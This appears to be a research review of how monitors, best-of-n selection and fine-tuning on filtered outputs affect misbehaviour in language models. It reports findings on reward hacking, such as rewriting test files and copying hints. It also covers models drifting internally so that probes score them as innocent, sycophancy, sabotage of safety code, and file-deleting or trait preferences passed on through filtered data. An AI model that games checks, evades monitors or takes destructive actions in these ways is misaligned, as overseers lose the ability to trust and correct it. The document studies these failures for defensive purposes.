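The researchers ran each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. To detect cheating, they used either a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a judge, which is a larger language model that reads the answer. These monitors affected only training. The researchers then measured cheating in all the answers the model produced, without filtering any out, so the results reflect the model's own tendency to cheat.

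In the main coding experiment, the model learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor and in most runs with a standard penalty from either monitor. Screening with a probe did not reliably prevent cheating, and screening with a judge did not help. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating more effectively, while weak or infrequent ones did not work.

The two methods had different effects inside the model. Wong and colleagues measured representation drift, the change in the probe's score (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it reads the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. A negative value means that the activations score as more innocent after training. Screening produced no drift, whereas a standard probe penalty produced an average drift of −0.24, and larger penalties tended to produce more.

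This difference follows from what each method rewards. A penalty lowers the model's reward whenever the probe reacts, so training favours any change that makes the probe react less, including changes to the internal states it reads. Screening removes the flagged answer, so training can't compare it with other answers. The model gets no reward specifically for lowering the probe's score, but also no direct signal that the flagged answer was wrong.

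The coding rewards show why cheating can still grow under screening. A program that runs and passes the tests earns 3.5 points, and one that runs but fails earns 0.5. Wong and colleagues consider a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, makes its errors at random, and subtracts 3 points from each answer it flags. Cheating then earns an average of 0.8 points, less than the average of about 1.25 for honest attempts that succeed 35% of the time. By the same calculation, cheating earns more than honest attempts if the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%.

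Under screening, a cheating answer that the monitor misses keeps all 3.5 points, while the average honest attempt earns 1.55. Because of this higher score, the update makes similar cheating answers more probable, even if few get through. Screening therefore depends heavily on the monitor catching nearly all the cheating.

When the researchers made the penalty very strong, by doubling its weight and making it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only incorrect answers. A model can also change internally without cheating. The researchers suppressed this form of cheating in new runs by using a probe trained on examples of it, but the average drift was −0.32.

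In the other two environments, Wong and colleagues then made the monitors more sensitive, used easier training questions, switched the probe from penalties to screening, and used a more capable judge to assign penalties. In medical chat, the improved probe method reduced cheating by 22.4 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In biographies, it reduced cheating by only 9 points, and a penalty would have worked slightly better than screening. The improved judge reduced cheating by 23.2 points in medical chat and 86.2 points in biographies.

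These results come from one small model and forms of cheating that the researchers could identify with certainty. In other settings, developers may not know what to look for. Even in this setting, Wong and colleagues report that no method completely removed cheating without reducing performance.

### Training for best-of-n

A developer who plans to use best-of-n can train the model for it by rewarding only the answer that the scorer selects. This puts less pressure on the model to make every candidate good. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed several such methods in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*.

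Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, the scorer can always tell which, and a single answer to a given prompt is wrong with probability p. Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the chance that one answer is right, 1 − p. Training for best-of-n increases the chance that at least one of n answers is right:

1 − pⁿ

The derivative of this expression, npⁿ⁻¹, measures how much the model gains from a small reduction in p. In ordinary training, the derivative is 1.

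| Chance that a single answer is wrong | Success rate with best-of-32 | Benefit of a small improvement, relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.03 |
| 95% | 80.6% | 6.5 |
| 99% | 27.5% | 23.4 |

A model that is wrong four times out of five still succeeds almost every time with best-of-32, so training puts very little pressure on it to improve. The pressure is much greater on prompts where the model almost always fails.

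Judging models by the best of n answers (best-of-n) can reverse their ranking. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of answering any question correctly, while another always answers half the questions correctly and always fails on the rest. With one answer per question, the second model does better, 50% to 20%. With best-of-32, the first succeeds 99.9% of the time and the second still only 50%. Training for best-of-n therefore favours varied attempts over consistently good ones.

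The same reasoning applies if the scorer is a safety filter and "wrong" means harmful. As long as the filter always finds a harmless candidate, training doesn't penalize the model for the harmful ones. A model could score almost perfectly in training while 80% of its individual answers were harmful, and removing the filter would let all of them through.

In practice, single-answer accuracy need not fall. Chow and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on mathematics problems using a learned scorer that could make mistakes. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% with best-of-32 and from 22% to 26% with a single answer. When the scorer is imperfect, training favors producing fewer wrong answers, since the scorer might choose one by mistake.

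Another version of the training used the true result to select answers. With 32 answers per problem, it raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 60% to 67%, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On programming problems, with 16 answers each, training for best-of-n raised this share from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary training lowered it to 59.8%.

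## Does training on accepted outputs remove the tendency?

Accepted-only fine-tuning can remove a tendency from the model, but only if the filter detects the bad outputs and the accepted examples cover the prompts that produce them. Ideally, the new model behaves without the filter exactly as the old model did with it. In practice, a filter may miss the same kind of output every time, and the prompts whose outputs are vetoed most often supply the fewest examples. In some experiments, the tendency grew stronger after training.

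### Sampling, filtering and imitating

Lambert notes that accepted-only fine-tuning has no standard version. Developers usually sample several answers to each prompt, keep the ones that pass a test or score well, and train the model to imitate them. They can then repeat these steps with the new model. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the developers sampled four answers per query from a model trained by reinforcement learning and kept about 1 million examples that passed their filters. They then trained an earlier saved version of the weights on these examples, instead of continuing with the model that wrote them.

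### The ideal case

The accepted answers to a prompt are random samples from the filtered distribution q. For a strict filter, Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show that the average log probability that a new model P gives to these answers is

−KL(q ‖ P) − H(q)

Training cannot change H(q), the entropy of q, so raising the average means lowering the KL divergence, and the average is highest when P equals q. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, training builds the veto's effect into the weights, at least for the prompts in the training set. The earlier filter reduced bad answers from 10% of candidates to 0.56% of released answers. A model that matched the released answers perfectly would produce 0.56% bad answers with no filter running, so its disposition would have changed.

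Real training leaves some error. Let δ be the divergence KL(q ‖ P) that remains on a prompt. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove that a strict filter would reject the new model's answers at a rate of at most

1 − e^(−δ)

If the filter rejects 10% of the original model's answers, δ is 0.105 before training, and the formula gives exactly 10%. Reducing δ to 0.05 guarantees a rejection rate of at most 4.9%, and reducing it to 0.01, at most 1%. But δ adds up over the whole answer, so in a 500-token answer, a total of 0.01 allows an average error of only 0.00002 per token.

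A low training loss does not guarantee a small δ, because the loss covers only the examples the developer sampled. Suppose the original model splits its probability between two acceptable answers, 60% to 40%, and the training set contains only the second. A model that fits this set perfectly will always give the second answer. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) analyse a case where the ideal target is the original model with its wrong answers removed. They show that standard fine-tuning can replace the model's preferences among the right answers with their frequencies in a small sample. Their alternative stops training on examples whose loss has already fallen the most.

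The direction of the divergence matters too. According to Dai and Du, a model that cannot match q exactly tends to spread its probability over all the accepted answers, and may give some to answers the filter would reject. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, so it tends to avoid rejected answers but may lose some accepted ones.

### Distilling best-of-n

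Best-of-n takes n times as much computation per answer. The system also can't stream text, since it has to finish every candidate before choosing one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason best-of-n is impractical for a live voice service. Developers can instead use best-of-n distillation, which trains a model to produce a single answer that resembles the one best-of-n would choose.

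If no two answers have the same score, the probability that best-of-n returns answer y is approximately

n × p(y) × F(y)ⁿ⁻¹

Here F(y) is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. In the formula, y is one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower. The simplest form of distillation is to fine-tune on the winners. *BOND* (2024) combines both directions of the KL divergence, so training encourages the model to cover all the likely winners and to avoid answers that would rarely win.

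*BOND* also has an iterated form, in which each round distils best-of-n from a recent version of the model instead of the original. With a fixed scorer and a perfect fit each time, k rounds of best-of-n give the same result as one round with nᵏ candidates, so three rounds of best-of-4 match one round of best-of-64.

The table gives two examples. In one, 90% of the original answers are bad, and the scorer ranks all of them below the good ones. In the other, 1% are bad, but the scorer ranks them above all the good ones.

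| Rounds of best-of-4 distillation | Equivalent n | Bad answers, ranked lowest | Bad answers, ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 66% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 16 | 19% | 15% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 4 | 256 | Almost 0% | 92% |

Training on accepted outputs can remove a very common fault, but it can also make a rare one the model's usual behaviour. Turning off the scorer afterwards would not help, because the preference is now in the weights.

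*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for models that repeatedly train on selected samples of their own output. Without other data, they converge on the highest-reward outputs and the variation in reward disappears. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' preferences shift in response to what the model shows them. An output with an early advantage then eventually displaces the others. If enough outside data is mixed in, the system settles into the same final state wherever it starts.

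### Repeating the same filter

A pass-or-fail filter doesn't rank the answers it accepts, so the result of repeated rounds depends on how it makes mistakes. Suppose first that its misses are random, so that every bad output has the same chance m of passing, and every good output has the chance g. One round of filtering and perfect imitation changes the odds of a bad output by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds × m/g

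Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are bad, and a filter passes every good output but only one in ten bad ones. Each round of training on the accepted outputs then divides the odds of a bad output by ten.

Now suppose the filter's misses are systematic. Again, 10% of the model's outputs are bad, but the filter always catches one kind, which makes up 9% of all outputs, and never catches another, which makes up 1%. In the first round the filter removes the 9%, leaving 1 bad output for every 90 good ones. After that, it accepts everything the model writes, so further rounds have no effect.

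| After round | Bad outputs, random misses | Bad outputs, systematic misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.1% |

Both filters catch 90% of the bad outputs at first, and with either one, 1.1% of outputs are still bad after one round, so a test at that stage would not distinguish them. In the second round, the filter with random misses still rejects about 1% of the samples, while the other rejects none. A developer could easily mistake that zero for success, but removing the remaining bad outputs would take a different filter.

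*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, a much simpler model. Repeated training on verified samples pulls the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. The model keeps improving if the verifier is unbiased. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model can improve for a while before it levels off or gets worse, and a strongly biased verifier makes it worse.

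### Prompts that drop out

The mathematical guarantee applies separately to each prompt, and a prompt with no accepted answers contributes nothing to training. If 99% of the answers to a prompt are bad and the developer samples four, a perfect filter rejects all four 96% of the time. The model then gets no example of a good answer to the kind of prompt where its tendency is strongest.

Prompts that stay in the training set may still have very unequal influence. Dai and Du note that if the developer pools all the accepted answers, each prompt counts in proportion to its pass rate. A prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% pass rate. Selecting by score across the whole set has a similar effect. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four candidates each, the five highest scores include two answers to one prompt and none to another. Keeping only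 the best answer to each prompt avoids this, but it trains the model on a bad answer when every candidate is bad.

Some developers use a stricter rule and keep a prompt only if every sampled answer passes. The effect on difficult prompts is severe:

| Chance that one answer passes | At least one of five passes | All five pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | 59% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |

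Lee and colleagues tested this rule on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. They sampled five answers to each prompt, kept the prompt only if a safety classifier passed all five, and fine-tuned the model on one of the five answers, chosen at random. Their safety score averages the rate of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of unnecessary refusals on a fourth, so lower is better. It rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training. The model had learned almost entirely from prompts it already handled safely.

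The researchers' own method gets acceptable answers to the difficult prompts by adding an instruction that says the request is harmful and the model should refuse. They filter these answers and then train the model to give them without the instruction. This reduced the score to 4.5% and cut harmful answers on HarmBench, one of the tests, from 35% to 9%. They used versions of the same classifier, Llama Guard 3, to filter the training data and to judge harmful answers, so the results could overlook any kind of harm that it consistently misses. The method also needs a model that can already recognize harmful requests, which a base model without safety training may not be able to do.

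### Bad beginnings and hidden computations

Even when a prompt has many accepted answers, the training set may contain no examples of recovering from a bad start. Suppose a model opens 10% of its answers with an unsafe sentence and always continues unsafely after it. A perfect filter removes all of those answers, so the unsafe opening has zero probability in the filtered distribution, which therefore doesn't specify what should follow it. A model could match that distribution perfectly and still continue unsafely if someone supplied the opening as a prefill.

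If the original model recovers from one bad opening in 100, a few recoveries pass the filter, about 11 in every 10,000 accepted answers. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) proposes that lasting suppression requires a model to practice from a wider range of partly misaligned states than it reaches on its own. Its training method therefore mixes answers to ordinary prompts with continuations of deliberately bad openings.

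Training a model to imitate accepted outputs also doesn't determine how it produces them. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer to a mathematics problem, 6, is disguised as part of the prompt. The model writes plausible reasoning that arrives at 6 and never mentions the hint. Without the hint, it answers 5. The first response would look to a filter like a correct answer with reasonable working. Training on it could reinforce solving the problem, copying the hint, or both, because the two computations give the same output until someone changes the hint.

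### Measurements with the filter off

Few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure an unwanted behaviour before and after fine-tuning on accepted outputs only, with no filter on the final outputs. Besides the test on Qwen3-8B, two experiments from 2026 are especially relevant. Both concern reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with disguised hints, and stopped before it relied on the hints almost completely. They sampled new answers, kept those with a correct result, and chose a subset in one of three ways:

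- They selected at random from the correct answers.
- They used TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at different points and checks whether the model can already give the right answer.
- They used their own method, GRIFT, which sorts answers into two groups by how training on each would change the weights. A strong language model then inspects 16 examples from each group to identify the one with the hacks.

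After fine-tuning on each subset, the models were tested with correct and incorrect hints. An answer counts as genuine if it stays correct when the hint is wrong. The hint-dependent share in the table is accuracy with correct hints minus genuine accuracy, and it roughly estimates how often the model relied on the hint.

| Model | Mathematics, genuine | Mathematics, hint-dependent | Programming, genuine | Programming, hint-dependent |
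|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 11.5% | 19.6% | 29.9% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 13.8% | 15.9% | 38.7% |
| TRACE | 35.0% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| GRIFT | 37.1% | 8.6% | 23.3% | 9.5% |

In programming, two of the three selection methods made the model more dependent on hints. Checking only for a correct result favours answers that copy the hint, because they pass more reliably than genuine attempts to solve the problem. GRIFT reduced the dependence by about two thirds in programming but by only a quarter in mathematics, where 12% of the answers its filter accepted failed the test with altered hints.

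In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with 108 model organisms, models deliberately trained to misbehave in a particular way. They compared several ways of training these models on their own outputs, measuring the misbehaviour before and after. In one comparison, a separate reward model chose which outputs to keep. Reward hacking became less common, but sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem) became more common.

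A control experiment suggests that the filter may not have caused the fall in reward hacking. When the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no selection, reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points and sycophancy hardly changed. Simply training on new prompts and the model's own most probable answers seems to have disrupted the hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is fragile because it takes many different forms, while sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of praise and agreement that persists under most kinds of selection.

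Choosing the highest-scoring candidate provably reduces a misbehaviour if higher scores consistently go with less of it, and increases it if they go with more. For most of the models and methods examined, the misbehaviour rate varied by less than 10 points between low-scoring and high-scoring candidates, so selection could change the rate only slightly. Drawing more candidates did not reliably reduce the misbehaviour.

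The training also affected behaviour it did not target. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and scores increased in 489 of 494 runs.

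## Can accepted outputs pass on the tendency that the filter rejected?

Accepted outputs can pass on a rejected tendency, even when none of them visibly shows it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models trained on filtered text became more likely to cheat at programming, name a particular favourite animal, or delete files. The text came from a different model or from the same model under a different prompt. A model trained on its own accepted answers to an unchanged prompt is at less risk, although it can still learn from bad answers that the filter misses.

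### Cheating that passed the filter

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a few missed examples. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. It can solve the puzzle or cheat, either by rewriting the test so that everything passes or by changing the target. The researchers know the original puzzle, so they can identify exactly which outputs are cheats.

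OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers, and sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept the 15,599 answers that passed the test file, a common way to filter training data. About 1.2% of these were cheats that passed because they had altered the test file. The researchers fine-tuned several smaller models on the accepted answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning that rewarded any answer that passed the test.

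After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated in 96% of its answers. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated with or without it. Testing the models right after fine-tuning, even with no filter running, would therefore have been falsely reassuring about the ones that later learned to cheat.

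The examples also seem to have taught a particular way of cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the 7B model cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, up from 3% originally. It mostly did so by copying expected values from the tests into its programs, so it had learned something more general than how to edit one file.

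To check whether the number of cheats mattered, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. The models trained on the 5% sets were the slowest to start cheating, and two of the three also levelled off at a lower rate.

When the researchers removed every cheat from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The remaining answers came from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated, but training on them did not pass on the habit. This result doesn't rule out transmission through clean examples in general, because o4-mini is not closely related to the Qwen models and nobody had encouraged it to cheat.

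### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) reports a different result from an experiment that did encourage cheating. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several visible tests, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the model can pass every test only by writing a special case for that one. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing. With that prompt, the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

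The researchers then built a training set with no cheating:

1. They sampled ten answers to each problem under the encouraging prompt.
2. A language model judged which answers cheated.
3. For each problem, they picked one honest answer at random and dropped the problem if there was none.
4. They checked the set by hand, ending up with 146 examples.
5. They removed the encouraging prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on what was left.

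On new problems from the same collection, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. In a control experiment, the researchers left the encouraging prompt in place during training, and cheating fell. The increase therefore came from changing the prompt between writing the answers and training on them, which Azarbal and colleagues call re-contextualization.

They also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers.

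| Model trained | Cheating before training | Effect of training with the prompt removed | Compared with training with the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Lower | Rose | More cheating |
| GPT-4o | Lower | Rose | More cheating |
| GPT-4.1-mini | High | Fell | More cheating |
| GPT-4.1 | High | Fell | More cheating |

The same honest answers could have opposite effects. Suppose that under an ordinary prompt, a model considers cheating in 10% of its answers and cheats in 5%. Under the encouraging prompt, it considers cheating in 60% and cheats in 30%. Removing the cheats leaves 70 of every 100 answers. In 30 of those, or 43% of the training set, the model considered cheating but decided against it.

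Training on this set without the encouraging prompt teaches the model to consider cheating in about 43% of its answers, up from 10%, but also to decide against it. Cheating still rises overall unless the model's chance of going through with it drops from 50% to below about 12%. A model that already considers cheating in 90% of its answers would instead learn to consider it less often, so it would cheat less.

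A model that matched the honest answers perfectly would never cheat, however often it considered doing so. The increase in cheating therefore depends on the model learning to reason about cheating more readily than it learns to refrain from it. One reader of the post predicted that longer training would eventually reduce cheating.

Readers also questioned whether the training data was as clean as it seemed. The final programs were honest, but the model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified the incorrect test in 20%. Azarbal and colleagues think the main explanation is that training rewarded the model for thinking about cheating as well as for writing an honest program.

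Another concern was that the judge had missed some cheats. Azarbal searched the examples for warning signs and removed two or three that the judge had overlooked. The researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

A third possibility was that filtering had mostly removed the problems where cheating was likely, leaving a misleading selection. Azarbal replied that with ten attempts per problem, even those with a lot of cheating usually yielded at least one honest answer.

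Readers also suggested training on the programs alone, without the reasoning. If cheating still rose, the programs would have to carry the tendency. Azarbal agreed that the test would be valuable. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of visible reasoning from that of hidden patterns in the programs. Hidden patterns are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they usually have little effect on unrelated models, whereas removing the prompt increased cheating relative to the control in every model tested.

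The researchers also reported that training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much cheating as training only on cheats with the prompt in place. One reader pointed out that keeping the prompt teaches the model to cheat when told to, which need not affect what it does otherwise. This makes the comparison less striking.

### Changing the prompt for other purposes

A hidden change of prompt can pass on more than cheating. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines solutions to mathematics problems that a model wrote after being shown the correct answer. A filter for correct answers accepts these solutions as readily as ones the model worked out itself. But training on them lowered scores on the MATH-500 mathematics test by 16.2 points compared with an otherwise identical procedure that hid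 the answer. Most of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer early and then justified it. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

The same mechanism can also reduce bad behaviour. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Azarbal and colleagues later had models write answers under prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained them on those answers under prompts that permitted it. The answers are more restrained than those the training prompt would normally produce, so the model learns to be restrained even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Lee and colleagues' safety method in the previous section works similarly, by removing an added instruction before training.

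A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the bad behaviour during training and removes it afterwards. This reduces the pressure on the model to learn to behave that way unprompted. Anthropic has described using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, though *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites evidence that it offers only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. In Countdown-Code, it nearly eliminated cheating once the request was removed, but the model solved fewer puzzles early in training and only partly recovered.

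MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary of that work, Claude models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. If learning to cheat can affect behavior this broadly, a filter that checks only for cheating could miss some of the effects.

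### Number sequences that transmit a preference

Some training data appears to have no connection to the tendency it passes on. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed any answer that was not a plain list in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student model, which was the original model without the owl prompt, on the accepted lists.

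The student developed a preference for owls. The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Students trained on the teacher's code showed the effect too.

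Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a student trained on the lists still became misaligned. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning also became misaligned, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers could reliably find signs of the teacher's traits in the data.

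The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. If the lists had contained ordinary clues about owls, an unrelated model should have been able to learn from them too.

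Cloud and colleagues also prove that when a teacher and student start with the same weights, a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. The reason is clearest when the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + εd, where d is the direction in which the teacher's own training moved it and ε is small. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when the weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. A gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by

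ηε JᵀJd

To see whether this points towards the teacher, take its dot product with d:

ηε |Jd|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher. The input can be a list of numbers or anything else that produces some difference in output. If the student starts from different weights, such as freshly initialised ones, most of the difference between the two models' outputs is unrelated to d, and the argument fails.

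The theorem covers only one small step, and it allows the product to be close to zero. A step in the teacher's general direction also may not change any particular behaviour. In the main owl experiment, the teacher had the same weights as the student before training and differed only in its prompt, so the theorem alone does not explain that result.

### How the preference gets through

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the trait prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's internal activity with and without the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, the student developed a similar vector during training, but students trained on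 lists from an unprompted teacher did not.

The researchers then altered the vectors directly. Lists generated with the teacher's prompt but without its vector had almost no effect on students, while lists generated with the vector but without the prompt passed on the preference. In a trained student, undoing the change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the preference.

This could explain why some traits spread and others don't. Across 16 animals, the effect of adding the vector to an untrained Qwen model predicted well whether a student would pick up the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had an effect. This could also explain why the base model matters. A vector for owls recognizably changes how a model talks about animals, but its side effects on numbers depend on the particular network. The student learns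 the vector from those side effects, and a different network would not connect them with owls.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the signal has no ordinary meaning. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. If the lists had contained weak but meaningful associations, such as cats with the number nine, the noise should have drowned them out. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

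They disagree about steering vectors, however. Students imitated the vector when researchers had used a vector to give the teacher its preference, but not when they had used a prompt. Training a vector directly on lists from a prompted teacher also failed. The two groups used different models and calculated their vectors differently, which may account for some of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues say that the vector does not explain the whole effect.

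### How robust is the effect?

Subliminal learning is easy to disrupt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was weak when the rank, or size, of the addition was very low or very high, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transmitted preference after full fine-tuning in three language models.

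The student's prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B under different system prompts, none of which mentioned wolves, on lists from a wolf-loving teacher. The table shows how often students with a rank-32 addition named the wolf. The original rate was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
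|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference was strong only when the test prompt matched a training prompt that gave the model a name. A developer could test for the preference under one prompt, find nothing, and then deploy the model under another prompt that triggers it.

These results make accidental transmission less likely in some settings but don't rule it out. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply there. Transmission also may not always require a shared base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. *Subliminal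 Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found some transmission between different models, but much weaker than within a single model.

### A habit of deleting files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested a more practical behaviour, deleting files and accounts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this, then had this teacher write 400 plans for 60 harmless tasks, such as listing directories or writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words like "delete", "purge" or "wipe". They then trained the original Llama model on the remaining plans.

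The researchers tested the student on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. They compared it with a control student whose teacher had learned from the same tasks in the same format, but with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one. In one test the models only stated a plan, while in the other they could investigate first and their actions took effect in a simulated environment.

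| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, simulated environment | Simulated episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control matters because training also taught both students to write short plans and act immediately. That style alone makes a destructive first action more likely, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference. The results varied widely between training runs, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the plan-only test.

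Examples that the filter missed do not seem to explain the result. A second filter, a language model told to flag any hint of disposal, removed one of 1,200 plans across the three runs. After retraining without that plan, the average rate was 41.8%. The accepted plans also used less consequential actions than the control teacher's plans, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious.

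Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that the filter itself created the signal. It discarded 84%, 39% and 68% of the deleting teacher's plans in the three runs, which removed some tasks from the training set. The selection of remaining tasks could carry information about the teacher even if every remaining plan was harmless. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter kept fewer plans, but the pattern was not statistically significant. With models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still spread, so heavy filtering is not necessary for the effect. The researchers could not identify what transmitted the habit.

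### Training a model on its own accepted answers

In accepted-only fine-tuning, the teacher and student can be the same model with the same prompt. The only difference from the teacher that the student can then learn is the one the filter creates.

This follows from the filtered distribution q(y) = p(y)A(y)/Z, where p is the model's own distribution, A is the chance that the filter accepts an answer, and Z is the overall acceptance rate. Imitating an answer changes the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), the gradient of its log probability. Averaged over the accepted answers, the first training step therefore has the direction

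Σ q(y) ∇log p(y) = (1/Z) Σ A(y) ∇p(y) = ∇log Z

So on average, the first step makes the model's answers more likely to pass the filter. If the filter accepts everything, Z is always 1 and the average step is zero, because the model is imitating statistical patterns that it already produces at the same rate.

If the answers instead come from another distribution r, such as the same model with an owl prompt, the average step is Σ r(y) ∇log p(y), which generally isn't zero even without a filter. This step moves the student towards everything the owl prompt changed, including the reasoning and the choice of numbers, and a filter can remove only the differences it detects.

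The control experiments are consistent with this. When Azarbal and colleagues kept the prompt the same, cheating fell. When Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, the students named the target animal or tree only 12% of the time.

| What passes on the tendency | Example | With the model's own answers and an unchanged prompt |
|---|---|---|
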